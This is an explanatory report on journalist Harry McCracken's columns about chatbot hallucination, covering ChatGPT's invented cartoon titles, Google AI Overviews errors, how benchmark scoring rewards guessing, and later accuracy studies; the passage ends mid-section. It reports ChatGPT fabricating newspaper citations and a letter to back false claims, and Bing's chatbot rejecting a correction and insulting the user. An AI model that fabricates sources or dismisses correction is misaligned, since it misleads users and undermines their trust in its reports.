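# Harry McCracken on AI hallucination and trust in chatbot answers

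## Who Harry McCracken is and why chatbots state false things

Harry McCracken is a technology journalist based in San Francisco and the global technology editor of the business magazine *Fast Company*. HumanX's *Harry McCracken*, a speaker page for an April 2026 conference, gives him that title. He joined the magazine in 2014 and writes its Plugged In newsletter, according to IFA Berlin's *Harry McCracken*. By his own account, he previously spent almost fourteen years at *PC World*, rising to editor in chief. He says he also founded the personal-technology site Technologizer in 2008 and was an editor at large at *Time* from February 2012 to May 2014. He has written in *Fast Company* about hallucinations, the usual name for false things that chatbots state as fact. Chatbots are products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer typed or spoken requests.

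McCracken's evidence is mostly his own use of the products, on subjects he knows well. He once edited *Animato*, a magazine about cartoons. When he tried out ChatGPT for Fast Company's *If ChatGPT doesn’t get a better grasp of facts, nothing else matters*, in January 2023, he repeatedly asked it to name the first TV cartoon and got several titles, some of them invented. His article on Polaroid's SX-70 camera won an award in 2011, and one of his test questions for Fast Company's *Google AI’s hilariously bad answers aren’t the big problem*, in 2024, was how instant cameras work. His knowledge helps him notice mistakes that most readers would miss. But a few questions he chose himself can't establish an error rate, which is the share of a test's answers that contain a mistake as that test defines it, and McCracken doesn't offer one. His subjects probably also make the products look worse than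 everyday questions would, because many facts about the history of animation are recorded in only a few documents, and language models are especially prone to getting such facts wrong.

### How a language model writes

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the program takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might follow, although it actually works with tokens, which are often fragments of words. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable next time. After many repetitions, those numbers encode grammar, style and many facts, because a program can hardly predict how "The Eiffel Tower is in" continues without storing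 the answer in some form.

To answer a question, the model makes the same kind of prediction, starting with the question as its text. It computes probabilities for the next word, and the software picks one, usually at random but weighted towards the likelier words, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The random choice is one reason why the same question can produce different answers.

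No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true, and no step in pretraining did either. According to *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to approximate. Large models still rarely misspell words, because spelling follows recurring patterns, but birthdays don't. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting pet photos. With millions of labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photo. A model that has learned the form of an answer but not the fact can still put a date where one belongs, and the sentence will read as smoothly as a true one.

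OpenAI wrote that explanation to accompany a research paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and got three different wrong titles. ChatGPT's answer named the right university but gave a date one year off.

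The paper's mathematical argument starts from a task that is easier than writing. Suppose a program only has to sort statements into valid and invalid, from a pile in which half are true and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this job if one reads its probabilities as verdicts: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting:

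error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact version subtracts two correction terms. These are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, as they tend to after pretraining. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the program can only guess when sorting right dates from wrong ones, so it is wrong half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate near 100%, about what one would expect of a program that has to guess one of 365 dates. The proof already assumes error-free training text, so removing errors from the text would not eliminate the problem.

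To estimate how often a model faces a fact like this, the paper uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who noticed that the share of items appearing only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new ones. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and large models seldom get it wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, cites a consistent finding that on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus, only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT supplied were hallucinated, far below the rates in earlier studies.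 The article treats this as episodic evidence, so it is weak support.

Chatbots also make errors that don't involve rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to the model receiving the word in chunks, called tokens, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, got it right. Models also repeat mistakes and myths from their training text.

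### Why grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers normally put a model through a second stage, post-training, which trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. This stage usually also aims to reduce hallucination, and a model could learn here to abstain by outputting "I don't know" instead of a guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare their models encourage guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

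Suppose a model's best guess on a question has a 10% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.1 points and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still be better at the 1-in-365 odds of a random birthday. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the 10% guess gains a point one time in ten and loses a point the other nine, for an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Abstaining is then better because it still scores 0.

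With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a nine-point penalty, that threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold in the instructions, as some school exams do, and to build it into the established tests. They doubt that adding specialised hallucination tests would help much while the main scoreboards still reward guessing.

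OpenAI has published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show each model's score per 100 questions, calculated from those figures under the two scoring rules.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |

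On the usual scoring, the older o4-mini does slightly better, even though it answered three out of four questions wrong. With the penalty, it falls far behind. The usual scoring can therefore obscure a large difference in wrong answers, but this comparison isn't evidence that scoring caused the difference, since the two models may differ in many other ways. The paper doesn't settle that question either. It relies on a proof about which answers score best and on the survey of tests, and it reports no experiment in which a model trained under the new scoring hallucinated less.

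Some evidence suggests that post-training does this kind of damage. The probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before post-training, but matched less closely afterwards. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), a co-author of the paper, blames scoring that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to prefer confident answers. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could show how confident the model is, but that their makers have no real incentive to add this: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." He seems right about the incentive. A chatbot that abstained on half of the questions it was asked, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, would lose many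 users to a rival that always answered.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. Axios reports that some expect it never to be fully fixed, while OpenAI says it is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two views are closer than they sound, since Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-calibrated model will make errors just after pretraining, and OpenAI accepts that some questions have no answer a model could find. Kalai and colleagues' example of a system that never hallucinates answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, but few people would pay for it. The practical dispute is over how often users will accept "I don't know" in exchange for fewer false answers.

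### What retrieval fixes and where it fails

Retrieval deals with rare facts differently. The system searches the web or a set of documents, adds passages that seem relevant to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. The model can then use facts that appeared only once, or never, in its training data. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that the company has shown above some search results since May 2024, also draw on web pages.

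But the final step is still the prediction loop described above, and the fetched text can itself be wrong. When an AI Overview recommended putting glue on pizza, the advice came from an old joke on Reddit. This report uses "hallucination" for any false statement that a model presents as fact, which includes the glue tip. Some researchers reserve the word for statements with no basis in the training text or the prompt, which would exclude it. Two tests of the same product could therefore report quite different error rates if they use different definitions.

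In other cases the source is accurate but the AI misreports it. McCracken got an AI Overview that credited Dr. Seuss with a book that was actually a magazine story. He couldn't find any web page that called it a book, which suggests that the AI introduced the mistake. The British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions, and its *Can you trust AI* lists misread information among the faults it found. Mistakes like these are harder to spot than advice to put glue on pizza, because they sound plausible.

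Sometimes the search turns up nothing useful. If the model's developers tuned it for tests that give no credit for abstaining, a made-up answer still has a better expected score than no answer. Retrieval also does little for tasks like counting letters, because the errors there don't come from a missing document.

An answer can also leave out something the reader needed. McCracken gave Google's explanation of instant cameras a C-minus because it skipped some critical details, though it wasn't plainly wrong. Such an omission isn't a hallucination under either definition, and checking only for false statements won't reveal it. To notice it, a reader has to know the subject already or read the pages the summary was meant to replace.

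## ChatGPT in January 2023: impressive prose, untrustworthy facts

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six weeks later, in a Fast Company article titled "If ChatGPT doesn't get a better grasp of facts, nothing else matters", McCracken wrote that it was a historic advance but that he couldn't trust it on any subject he knew much about. The version on the magazine's Middle East site has no byline or date, but its subject matches McCracken's background in animation, and its mention of six weeks suggests a date of about 11 January 2023.

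McCracken was impressed by how well ChatGPT handled requests and by its clear, organised prose. He thought its arrival might mark a new era for the technology industry, if not for humanity, and at first sight it seemed more impossible to him than the first iPhone had. But he also complained that the quality of the writing made false statements convincing.

### The TV cartoon test

McCracken asked ChatGPT "What was the first TV cartoon?" several times and got a different answer each time. One was *The Flintstones*, which ABC first broadcast in 1960. Another was a 1949 NBC series about Pinocchio, for which ChatGPT named two creators. It also gave a Max Fleischer cartoon that it said aired on 30 April 1933, an experimental Bray Studios cartoon from 1930, and a 1929 show it called *The Funk Popilin Show*.

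*The Flintstones* was a real show, but it came a decade too late. The other titles either didn't exist or bore little resemblance to ChatGPT's descriptions. The supposed Fleischer cartoon, *The Adventures of Peg o' the Ring*, was a live-action cinema serial from 1916, and Fleischer had nothing to do with it. McCracken never worked out where *The Funk Popilin Show* came from, and there may be no source, since a language model can make up a title.

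The usual answer is *Crusader Rabbit*, which ChatGPT mentioned in passing a couple of times. According to TVLine's *This Near-Forgotten Cartoon Was The First Animated Show Made For Television*, this serial about a heroic rabbit and his tiger sidekick first aired on a Los Angeles station on 1 August 1950, in four-minute chapters. McCracken notes a couple of earlier candidates. *Today's Video Link*, a post on the blog News From ME, explains that people disagree because the earlier shows told stories through drawings that barely qualified as animation, and *Crusader Rabbit* itself had very little movement. The right answer therefore depends on how much a cartoon has to move, but a series from 1960 or a live-action serial could not be the first TV cartoon under any definition.

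When a chatbot gives five different answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least four of them are wrong. A reader who knew nothing about animation could have discovered this by asking the question again. But getting the same answer every time doesn't show that it is right. In November 2023, the Chicago Manual of Style's blog ran a similar test, asking about the copyright status of Turabian, a guide for student writers. CMOS Shop Talk's *What Do Chatbots Know?* (2023) reports that repeated attempts almost always produced the same false claim, that the book was now in the public domain.

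McCracken doesn't say how many times he asked, and a columnist has good reason to print the strangest answers. His choice of subject mattered too, since people who tried both famous and obscure subjects found a large difference. CMOS Shop Talk, for example, was more likely to get an accurate answer about the copyright of a famous book, *Fahrenheit 451*. Jonathan May, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, asked for books about two American presidents. In *ChatGPT is great at what it's designed to do*, May (2023) reports that the list for Abraham Lincoln was reasonable apart from one wrong entry, but that only two entries were correct for the much more obscure William Henry Harrison. When May repeated the request, again only two entries were correct, and the other three books didn't exist or had different authors.

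In April 2023, three historians of computing ran a test much like McCracken's, described in *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications about Percy Ludgate* (Coghlan, Randell and O'Boyle, 2023). They questioned ChatGPT about Ludgate, an Irishman who designed a mechanical computer in the early twentieth century. They chose him partly because errors would be easy to see, since historians know little about him but have researched it carefully. In a message to a mailing list, Randell (2023) put the share of "fake facts" in the answers to their twelve questions at 48%. That figure goes further than anything in McCracken's column, but it describes only one subject.

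### Mistakes that sound right

McCracken writes that ChatGPT tended to get the order of events wrong and to merge people with similar backgrounds. Like a student who hadn't prepared, it also made vague statements that required no knowledge of the topic.

Even answers that were mostly accurate often contained a basic error or two. ChatGPT credited John Sculley, a former chief executive of Apple, with Apple's iPod, which came out eight years after he left the company. The claim sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't remember the dates. McCracken expected some readers to spot the error immediately and others to miss it, and he asked whether anyone would bother to check.

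In February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. An executive asked it for the main points of an earnings report from the clothing company Gap, and the researcher Dmitri Brereton later found that the answer gave the wrong figure for Gap's operating margin. Fortune (2023) observed that both employees and users seemed to trust well-written answers, so mistakes at a public event could go unnoticed for days. Microsoft had good reason to check the answer before showing it publicly, and the correct figures were in a published report.

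Expertise may be less help in spotting ChatGPT's errors than McCracken's column implies. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (February 2023) describes scientific errors so credible that even an expert would find them hard to detect. McCracken may therefore have missed some mistakes himself.

Asking for a source didn't solve the problem either. ChatGPT described Ludgate as a civil engineer and, when asked for evidence, cited an *Irish Times* article from 14 October 1922. Asked for the full text, it supplied a headline, a page number and a paragraph in the style of the period. The historians looked up that issue and found no such article. They checked five *Irish Times* items that ChatGPT had cited, and none existed.

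Ludgate had worked as an accountant, but ChatGPT's answers denied this. When the questioner corrected it, the chatbot apologized and supported the correction with a quotation from a letter it had made up earlier. It took a search of century-old newspapers to disprove claims that ChatGPT had produced after a few seconds of typing.

### How a false answer could enter the record

McCracken was concerned about people who sincerely used ChatGPT for research, believed its mistakes and passed them on. This worried him more than students having it do their homework, which many commentators feared at the time. Once these mistakes had spread, he wrote, it would be "awfully hard to strike them from the record". He compared ChatGPT's output to what a rogue engineer might produce to poison humanity's shared knowledge.

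McCracken didn't explain this ranking in detail, but there is a good case for it. A cheating student's essay usually goes to a teacher who knows the subject, and few others read it. Someone doing sincere research may put the same mistake in an article or on a web page, where others can copy it. The spread of chatbot errors was still a prediction in January 2023, and McCracken gave no example of one that had spread.

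Human errors about Ludgate were already widespread on the web. Coghlan and colleagues list some of them, including the claim that he designed his machine around 1907. They trace that claim to a popular book on Irish science and its author's articles, and say he began around 1903. ChatGPT also said his interest in computing began in 1907. The model may well have picked up the date from those web pages, although the historians didn't test this. If so, the example supports McCracken's point about how long errors last, but it also shows that the record contained errors before chatbots.

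By March 2023 there was a clearer case involving chatbots. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that when people asked Bing whether Google had shut down its own chatbot, Bard, Bing said yes and cited as evidence a news article about Bard making the same mistake. The article discussed a tweet in which a user had received the false answer from Bard, which had cited a joke on the forum Hacker News.

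A similar problem appeared in ordinary search results. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that *The Atlantic* asked Google for an African country whose name starts with K, and the result, powered by ChatGPT, was that there wasn't one. Many people would recognize this error because they know of Kenya, but few questions have such widely known answers.

*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a case in professional research too, in which a lawyer presented a court with fake cases from ChatGPT. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up citations, but most web pages have no opposing side to check them.

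These cases support the first half of McCracken's worry, that people and machines would pass on false answers. They provide less evidence about the second half, that such errors would be hard to remove. Anyone could disprove the Bard story by opening Bard, but errors about someone like Ludgate are more likely to last because few people would recognise them.

### OpenAI's warnings and Microsoft's plans

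McCracken gave OpenAI credit for not overselling ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a preview of progress" and acknowledged that much work remained on truthfulness. OpenAI also warned in its FAQ that ChatGPT "can occasionally produce incorrect answers". McCracken welcomed the admission but said that in his experience incorrect answers were far more frequent than "occasionally" suggested.

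McCracken doubted that ChatGPT would remain an experiment for long. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI and, according to a Semafor report he cited, was considering investing another $10 billion for a 49% stake. He also cited a report in *The Information* that Microsoft planned to build the technology into a range of its products. Bing could become more conversational, and Word could draft business documents. He noted that GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, might be running these features by the time they arrived, and he hoped it would be a breakthrough in accuracy. He wasn't surprised that Google was wary of adding anything similar to its search engine, even though its own researchers had invented the transformer, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT.

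Google's caution didn't last. Fortune (2023) reported that by mid-February, Microsoft had made the $10 billion investment and announced its new Bing, and Google had launched Bard. That April, *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023) identified several factual mistakes in both Bing and Bard.

When McCracken corrected Bing on the history of his own high school, the chatbot rejected the correction and at one point replied, "You are only making yourself look foolish and stubborn," according to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s new Bing AI chatbot is already insulting and gaslighting users* (2023). Microsoft responded that the system was a preview, that it expected mistakes, and that feedback would help improve it. OpenAI had taken much the same position in January, but Microsoft's chatbot was part of a search engine, which people use to look up facts.

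GPT-4 followed in March. When asked how OpenAI had made it less prone to hallucination, co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." His colleague Jakub Pachocki was slightly more specific, telling Fortune (2023) that the model's larger size and additional training data seemed to be part of the reason. Outsiders could not tell from either answer whether this was the breakthrough McCracken had hoped for, and would need later measurements to judge.

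### Whether nothing else matters

The column ends with uses McCracken liked. He thought ChatGPT was at its best when a request left it some leeway on facts. The technology journalist Casey Newton had asked ChatGPT which shoes every man should own, and the answer included oxfords, loafers, sneakers and Chelsea boots. McCracken pointed out that readers don't need to be footwear experts to judge such a list, and that bad shoe advice wouldn't corrupt society. His colleague Jared Newman had been entertaining his children with ChatGPT bedtime stories in which they were the heroes.

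These examples contradict a literal reading of the headline, because a program's errors about the history of the iPod don't make its bedtime stories any worse.

May saw similar strengths in ChatGPT but drew a different conclusion. He argued that people who dismissed it for its factual errors were missing the point, because nobody had explicitly designed language models to look things up. People had already been using Google to find facts for about 25 years, and May used it to check the book titles ChatGPT gave him. He saw more promise in tasks where accuracy matters less. He tried ChatGPT as an improv comedy partner and suggested using it to write a bad first draft, which can help a writer stuck on an empty page.

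McCracken and May therefore agree that ChatGPT made up facts and that it was useful for invention. Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor at New York University, made the same distinction in Popular Science's *Microsoft’s take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy*. He thought chatbots might be good for jokes or recipe ideas, which have no single right answer, but less good for historical facts.

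May and McCracken disagree about whose problem ChatGPT's errors are. May thinks people who want facts from ChatGPT have chosen the wrong tool. McCracken expected them to choose it anyway and to spread what they found. McCracken has the better argument, because ChatGPT produces a biography as readily as a story, and in the same fluent prose. May's advice also assumed that people would keep using a separate search engine for facts. PBS republished May's essay on 5 February 2023, and within days Microsoft announced that it was putting a chatbot into Bing.

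May's own experiment shows how much a user would need to know. He told ChatGPT the absurd lie that presidents must write a biography of a former president during their first hundred days, and it rejected the claim, as most readers would have done without help. But when he credited a Harrison biography to the wrong historian, ChatGPT accepted this and later repeated it with a publication date.

Writing and fact-finding are also harder to separate than either man's examples suggest. A first draft of a school report on Harrison contains dates and book titles, and a business document drafted in Word contains figures. People asking for help with the wording will also get factual claims, and may not think to check them. Shoe advice is safer because readers can judge it by looking at it. McCracken's headline is too strong for bedtime stories, but much closer to the truth for any text whose readers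 will rely on its facts.

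## Google's AI Overviews in 2024: why he worried more about small errors

By the spring of 2024, people could get machine-written answers without opening a chatbot. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May, and Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, promised "information you can trust in the blink of an eye", according to The New Daily (2024). Within days, users were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended eating rocks or putting glue on pizza. McCracken responded with a Fast Company column, "Google AI's hilariously bad answers aren't the big problem". It probably dates from the last days of May, because he wrote that the uproar had begun the previous week, and Fortune (2024) was covering it on 23 May.

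### Glue, rocks and a hoax

When people searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", Google's AI Overview suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* found the same advice in an eleven-year-old Reddit comment, whose author added that the glue would give the pizza "a little unique flavor". Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year at the time, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users*. McCracken thought Google's algorithm relied far too heavily on old Reddit posts.

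The rock diet started as satire in *The Onion*, which a geological software company republished on its website. Reid explained in Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post that Quartz dates to 30 May, that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web pages treat the question seriously. The system found the company's page, one of the few on the subject, and summarised it faithfully.

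McCracken was more troubled by a summary that repeated the false claim that Barack Obama is Muslim. Domus' *How’s Google’s AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) traces the error to an academic text titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", which debunked the claim.

Google could make this kind of mistake without AI Overviews. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes*, which collected and checked about two dozen bad summaries, describes one about presidents who had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The summary credited Andrew Johnson, who died in 1875, with 14 degrees, the latest from 2012. Its source was a humorous alumni article about graduates who shared presidents' names. After the AI Overview disappeared, Google still showed the same joke as a featured snippet, an older format that displays an answer from one web page above the results.

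At least one of the shocking screenshots was fake. It seemed to show an AI Overview advising a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. McCracken evidently meant this one when he called an example about depression "a pretty obvious hoax", and Reid wrote that no such summary had ever appeared. The New Daily nevertheless listed it as advice that users had received. McCracken noticed several articles in Google's own results that treated the hoax as real, and he remarked that people excel at spreading misinformation without help from generative AI.

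### Errors that don't look like errors

McCracken found the vast majority of the AI Overviews he saw "adequately accurate and clear", and he said the bizarre ones weren't typical. He thought AI Overviews had far more guardrails than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini chatbot, and they often reminded him of featured snippets. He was harsher about Perplexity, a start-up's AI search engine, which he found "far too prone to hallucination".

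It bothered McCracken that generative AI rehashes text without understanding it, which he thought made it inherently sloppy. "Being almost right but not quite isn't close enough," he wrote. The summary that misidentified the Dr. Seuss magazine story *King Grimalken and the Wishbones* as a book was almost right. He noted that the C-minus explanation of instant cameras would never become a social-media joke.

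Absurd errors are easy to spot. When people read that glue belongs on pizza, they laugh and share a screenshot, and Google removes the summary. But readers go on believing a slightly wrong fact about Dr. Seuss, and Google may never hear about it because nobody shares a screenshot. McCracken even thought Google might have done the public a favour by failing so visibly, because the glue tip reminded people, in terms anyone could understand, that AI makes mistakes.

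A Proof News reporter independently reached the same conclusion after searching for the cost of commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area. The summary gave an average of $12,650.56 a year, or about $50 a day. Those figures were in the cited study, but they measured the hypothetical wages people lose by spending time commuting, not what they pay for trains or petrol. The reporter was "far more worried" about this sort of error than about the glue, because people might believe it.

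McCracken's own examples are harmless, which weakens his case. Few people will suffer from thinking that Dr. Seuss wrote one more book, but someone who followed the advice about rocks could end up in hospital. The damage from an error depends on how many people see it, how many believe it and what they then do.

Medical searches are a better example of what he feared. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a paper on medical AI Overviews, cites an audit in which the vast majority of summaries about baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards. A parent may act on such an answer without noticing that a warning is missing.

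McCracken worried that people would stop opening the pages below the summaries, and that the C-minus explanation would become the world's default understanding of instant cameras. He left aside, for another newsletter, whether AI Overviews would destroy the media business by discouraging clicks on sites like Fast Company's.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. The type of search may explain some of that gap, since questions produce summaries especially often and a short answer may be all the user wanted. Google disputes that websites are losing out. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, wrote that the company still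 sent billions of clicks to websites every day, although that could be true even after a large fall. It matters more for McCracken's argument about errors that hardly anyone was checking the summaries' sources. People clicked on a link inside the summary in just 1% of visits to pages with one.

### How many wrong summaries a small error rate produces

McCracken complained that Google hadn't said what percentage of AI Overviews fell short, or what percentage it would accept. He argued that at Google's scale, "even a minuscule percentage" of bad responses would affect millions of people.

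The arithmetic supports him. Google (2025) reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 13.7 billion a day. Pew Research Center found a summary on 18% of the searches it studied, so suppose that one search in five shows one. If only 0.1% of those summaries are wrong, the daily total is:

13.7 billion × 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 2.7 million wrong summaries

The one-in-five share is an assumption that applies American data from 2025 to the whole world. The total would have been smaller when McCracken wrote, because AI Overviews had only just reached the general public in the United States. But even a tenth of that total would be a million wrong summaries in four days. The share has since grown. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites estimates of 43% and 48% from two web-analytics companies, either of which would more than double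 the total.

AI Overviews could make many errors in total and still be reliable. At this error rate, 999 out of 1,000 summaries would be right, which is probably a better record than that of the web pages they draw on. Judging the product requires the actual error rate, which McCracken didn't have.

### Google's reply in 2024

Google first defended AI Overviews by telling Fortune that the examples were "generally very uncommon queries". That was true of the question about rocks, but cheese sliding off a pizza is a common enough problem.

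Reid went further in her blog post, writing that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other products might, because Google built them to show only information that top web results support. She said their errors usually came from misreading a query or a web page, or from a shortage of good information. She was using "hallucinate" in its narrow sense, but the Dr. Seuss book may count even under that definition.

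Reid also wrote that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no figure for either. She published only a rate for violations of Google's content policies, which Google had found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the rate excludes most of the errors McCracken was worried about, such as a magazine story described as a book.

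Google had made more than a dozen technical changes by then. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire, and restricted the use of forum posts where they might give misleading advice. It also tightened the rules on when a summary appears, including for health searches. Most of the changes Reid listed were aimed at answers like the ones about glue and rocks, and would have done little to prevent errors like the one about Dr. Seuss.

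### The Oumi analysis of 2026

In April 2026, an outside estimate of the error rate came from the AI start-up Oumi, which had tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times*. The Star also ran the Times article, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi found that 85% of the summaries were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

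Oumi used the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which are hard by design. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, reports scores below 50% for the leading models of the time. Webb (2026) describes Oumi's procedure in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, a company post that also advertises Oumi's products. Software entered each question into Google and took a screenshot of the summary. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the summary with the reference answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the passages the summary cited.

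Oumi counted a summary as correct if it answered the question correctly, and didn't check whether any additional facts were true, so the 91% could include the kind of near-miss McCracken described. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a summary that gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. If the question asked only for his age, that summary would count as correct.

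The sample was also smaller than the coverage suggested. Oumi left out summaries whose cited passages it couldn't locate, and its results for Gemini 3 cover 1,609 questions. Only 39% of those summaries were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages. An unsupported claim can still be true, since the evidence may be elsewhere on the page, but a reader who follows the link may not find it.

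For a direct comparison of the two models, Oumi had just 158 questions.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

The fall in wrong answers amounts to about eight questions, too few to prove much. The decline in supported answers is larger. The *Times* article and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* both present the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers. But Webb's percentages add up to 100 only if they are shares of all 158 answers, which would make the shares of correct answers about 42% and 60%. This small error by journalists, like those in AI Overviews, looks right and is easy to repeat.

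Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the *Times* that the analysis had "serious holes" and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". In a statement to Ortiz for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the company also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark "known for being full of errors".

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a paper presenting Google's corrected set of 1,000 questions, points out that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, but even 3 points would be a third of the 9% that Oumi marked wrong. Oumi staff checked samples of the AI grader's verdicts by hand and found few mistakes, but Webb gives the size of only one sample, which had just 25 summaries.

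Google's objection that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for is stronger. Maarten Sap, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid", although he considered outside tests essential. Everyday questions are probably easier than SimpleQA's, which would make the true error rate lower than 9%, but counting errors in the additional facts would raise it. Google could resolve this by publishing results from real searches, but Ortiz quotes the data scientist David Bader as saying that it has released no independently verified accuracy data. Google has published a test in which Gemini 3, working without search, got 28% of the answers wrong, and it says AI Overviews are more accurate.

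The most widely repeated number from the analysis, the *Times*'s figure of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is the least reliable. Nine per cent of 5 trillion searches a year is about 51 million an hour, but that assumes a summary on every search. With a summary on one search in five, it would be about 10 million. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives up to 225 billion a year, which implies a summary on half of all searches. All these totals apply an error rate from deliberately difficult questions to everything people type into Google.

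The individual errors the *Times* found are better evidence for McCracken, because they are more like the Dr. Seuss error than the glue one. One summary said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it was 1986. Another named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, although Google had found a tourism website with the right one. Neither answer would make most readers suspicious. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, did notice an error when a summary told him there were no credible reports that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He had just seen a news story saying that Hogan's wife might sue over his death.

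## Whether chatbot answers have become more reliable since

A search for columns under McCracken's byline since mid-2024 found none that shows whether he has changed his mind about chatbots. Fast Company's *Why vibecoding your own apps is so amazing—and exasperating* is a personal account of coding with AI, but a summary on thenote.app doesn't name the writer, so it can't count as evidence of McCracken's views. The writer used Replit, a web-based tool that builds apps from plain descriptions, to make a note-taking app and another that detects the locations of his grandmother's old photographs. In the process he lost more than a thousand of the photographs, an error much easier to notice than a wrong date in a summary, and he recovered them only because he had backups.

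Other people's findings are still relevant to McCracken's two main claims. In 2023 he argued that chatbots had to get much better with facts, and in 2024 he worried that readers would miss errors that sound plausible.

### Fewer errors by OpenAI's count

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model's answers were 45% less likely to contain a factual error than the older GPT-4o's, Fortune (2025) reported. The test used anonymised prompts and allowed web search. With "thinking" switched on, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, GPT-5 was 80% less likely to make an error than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

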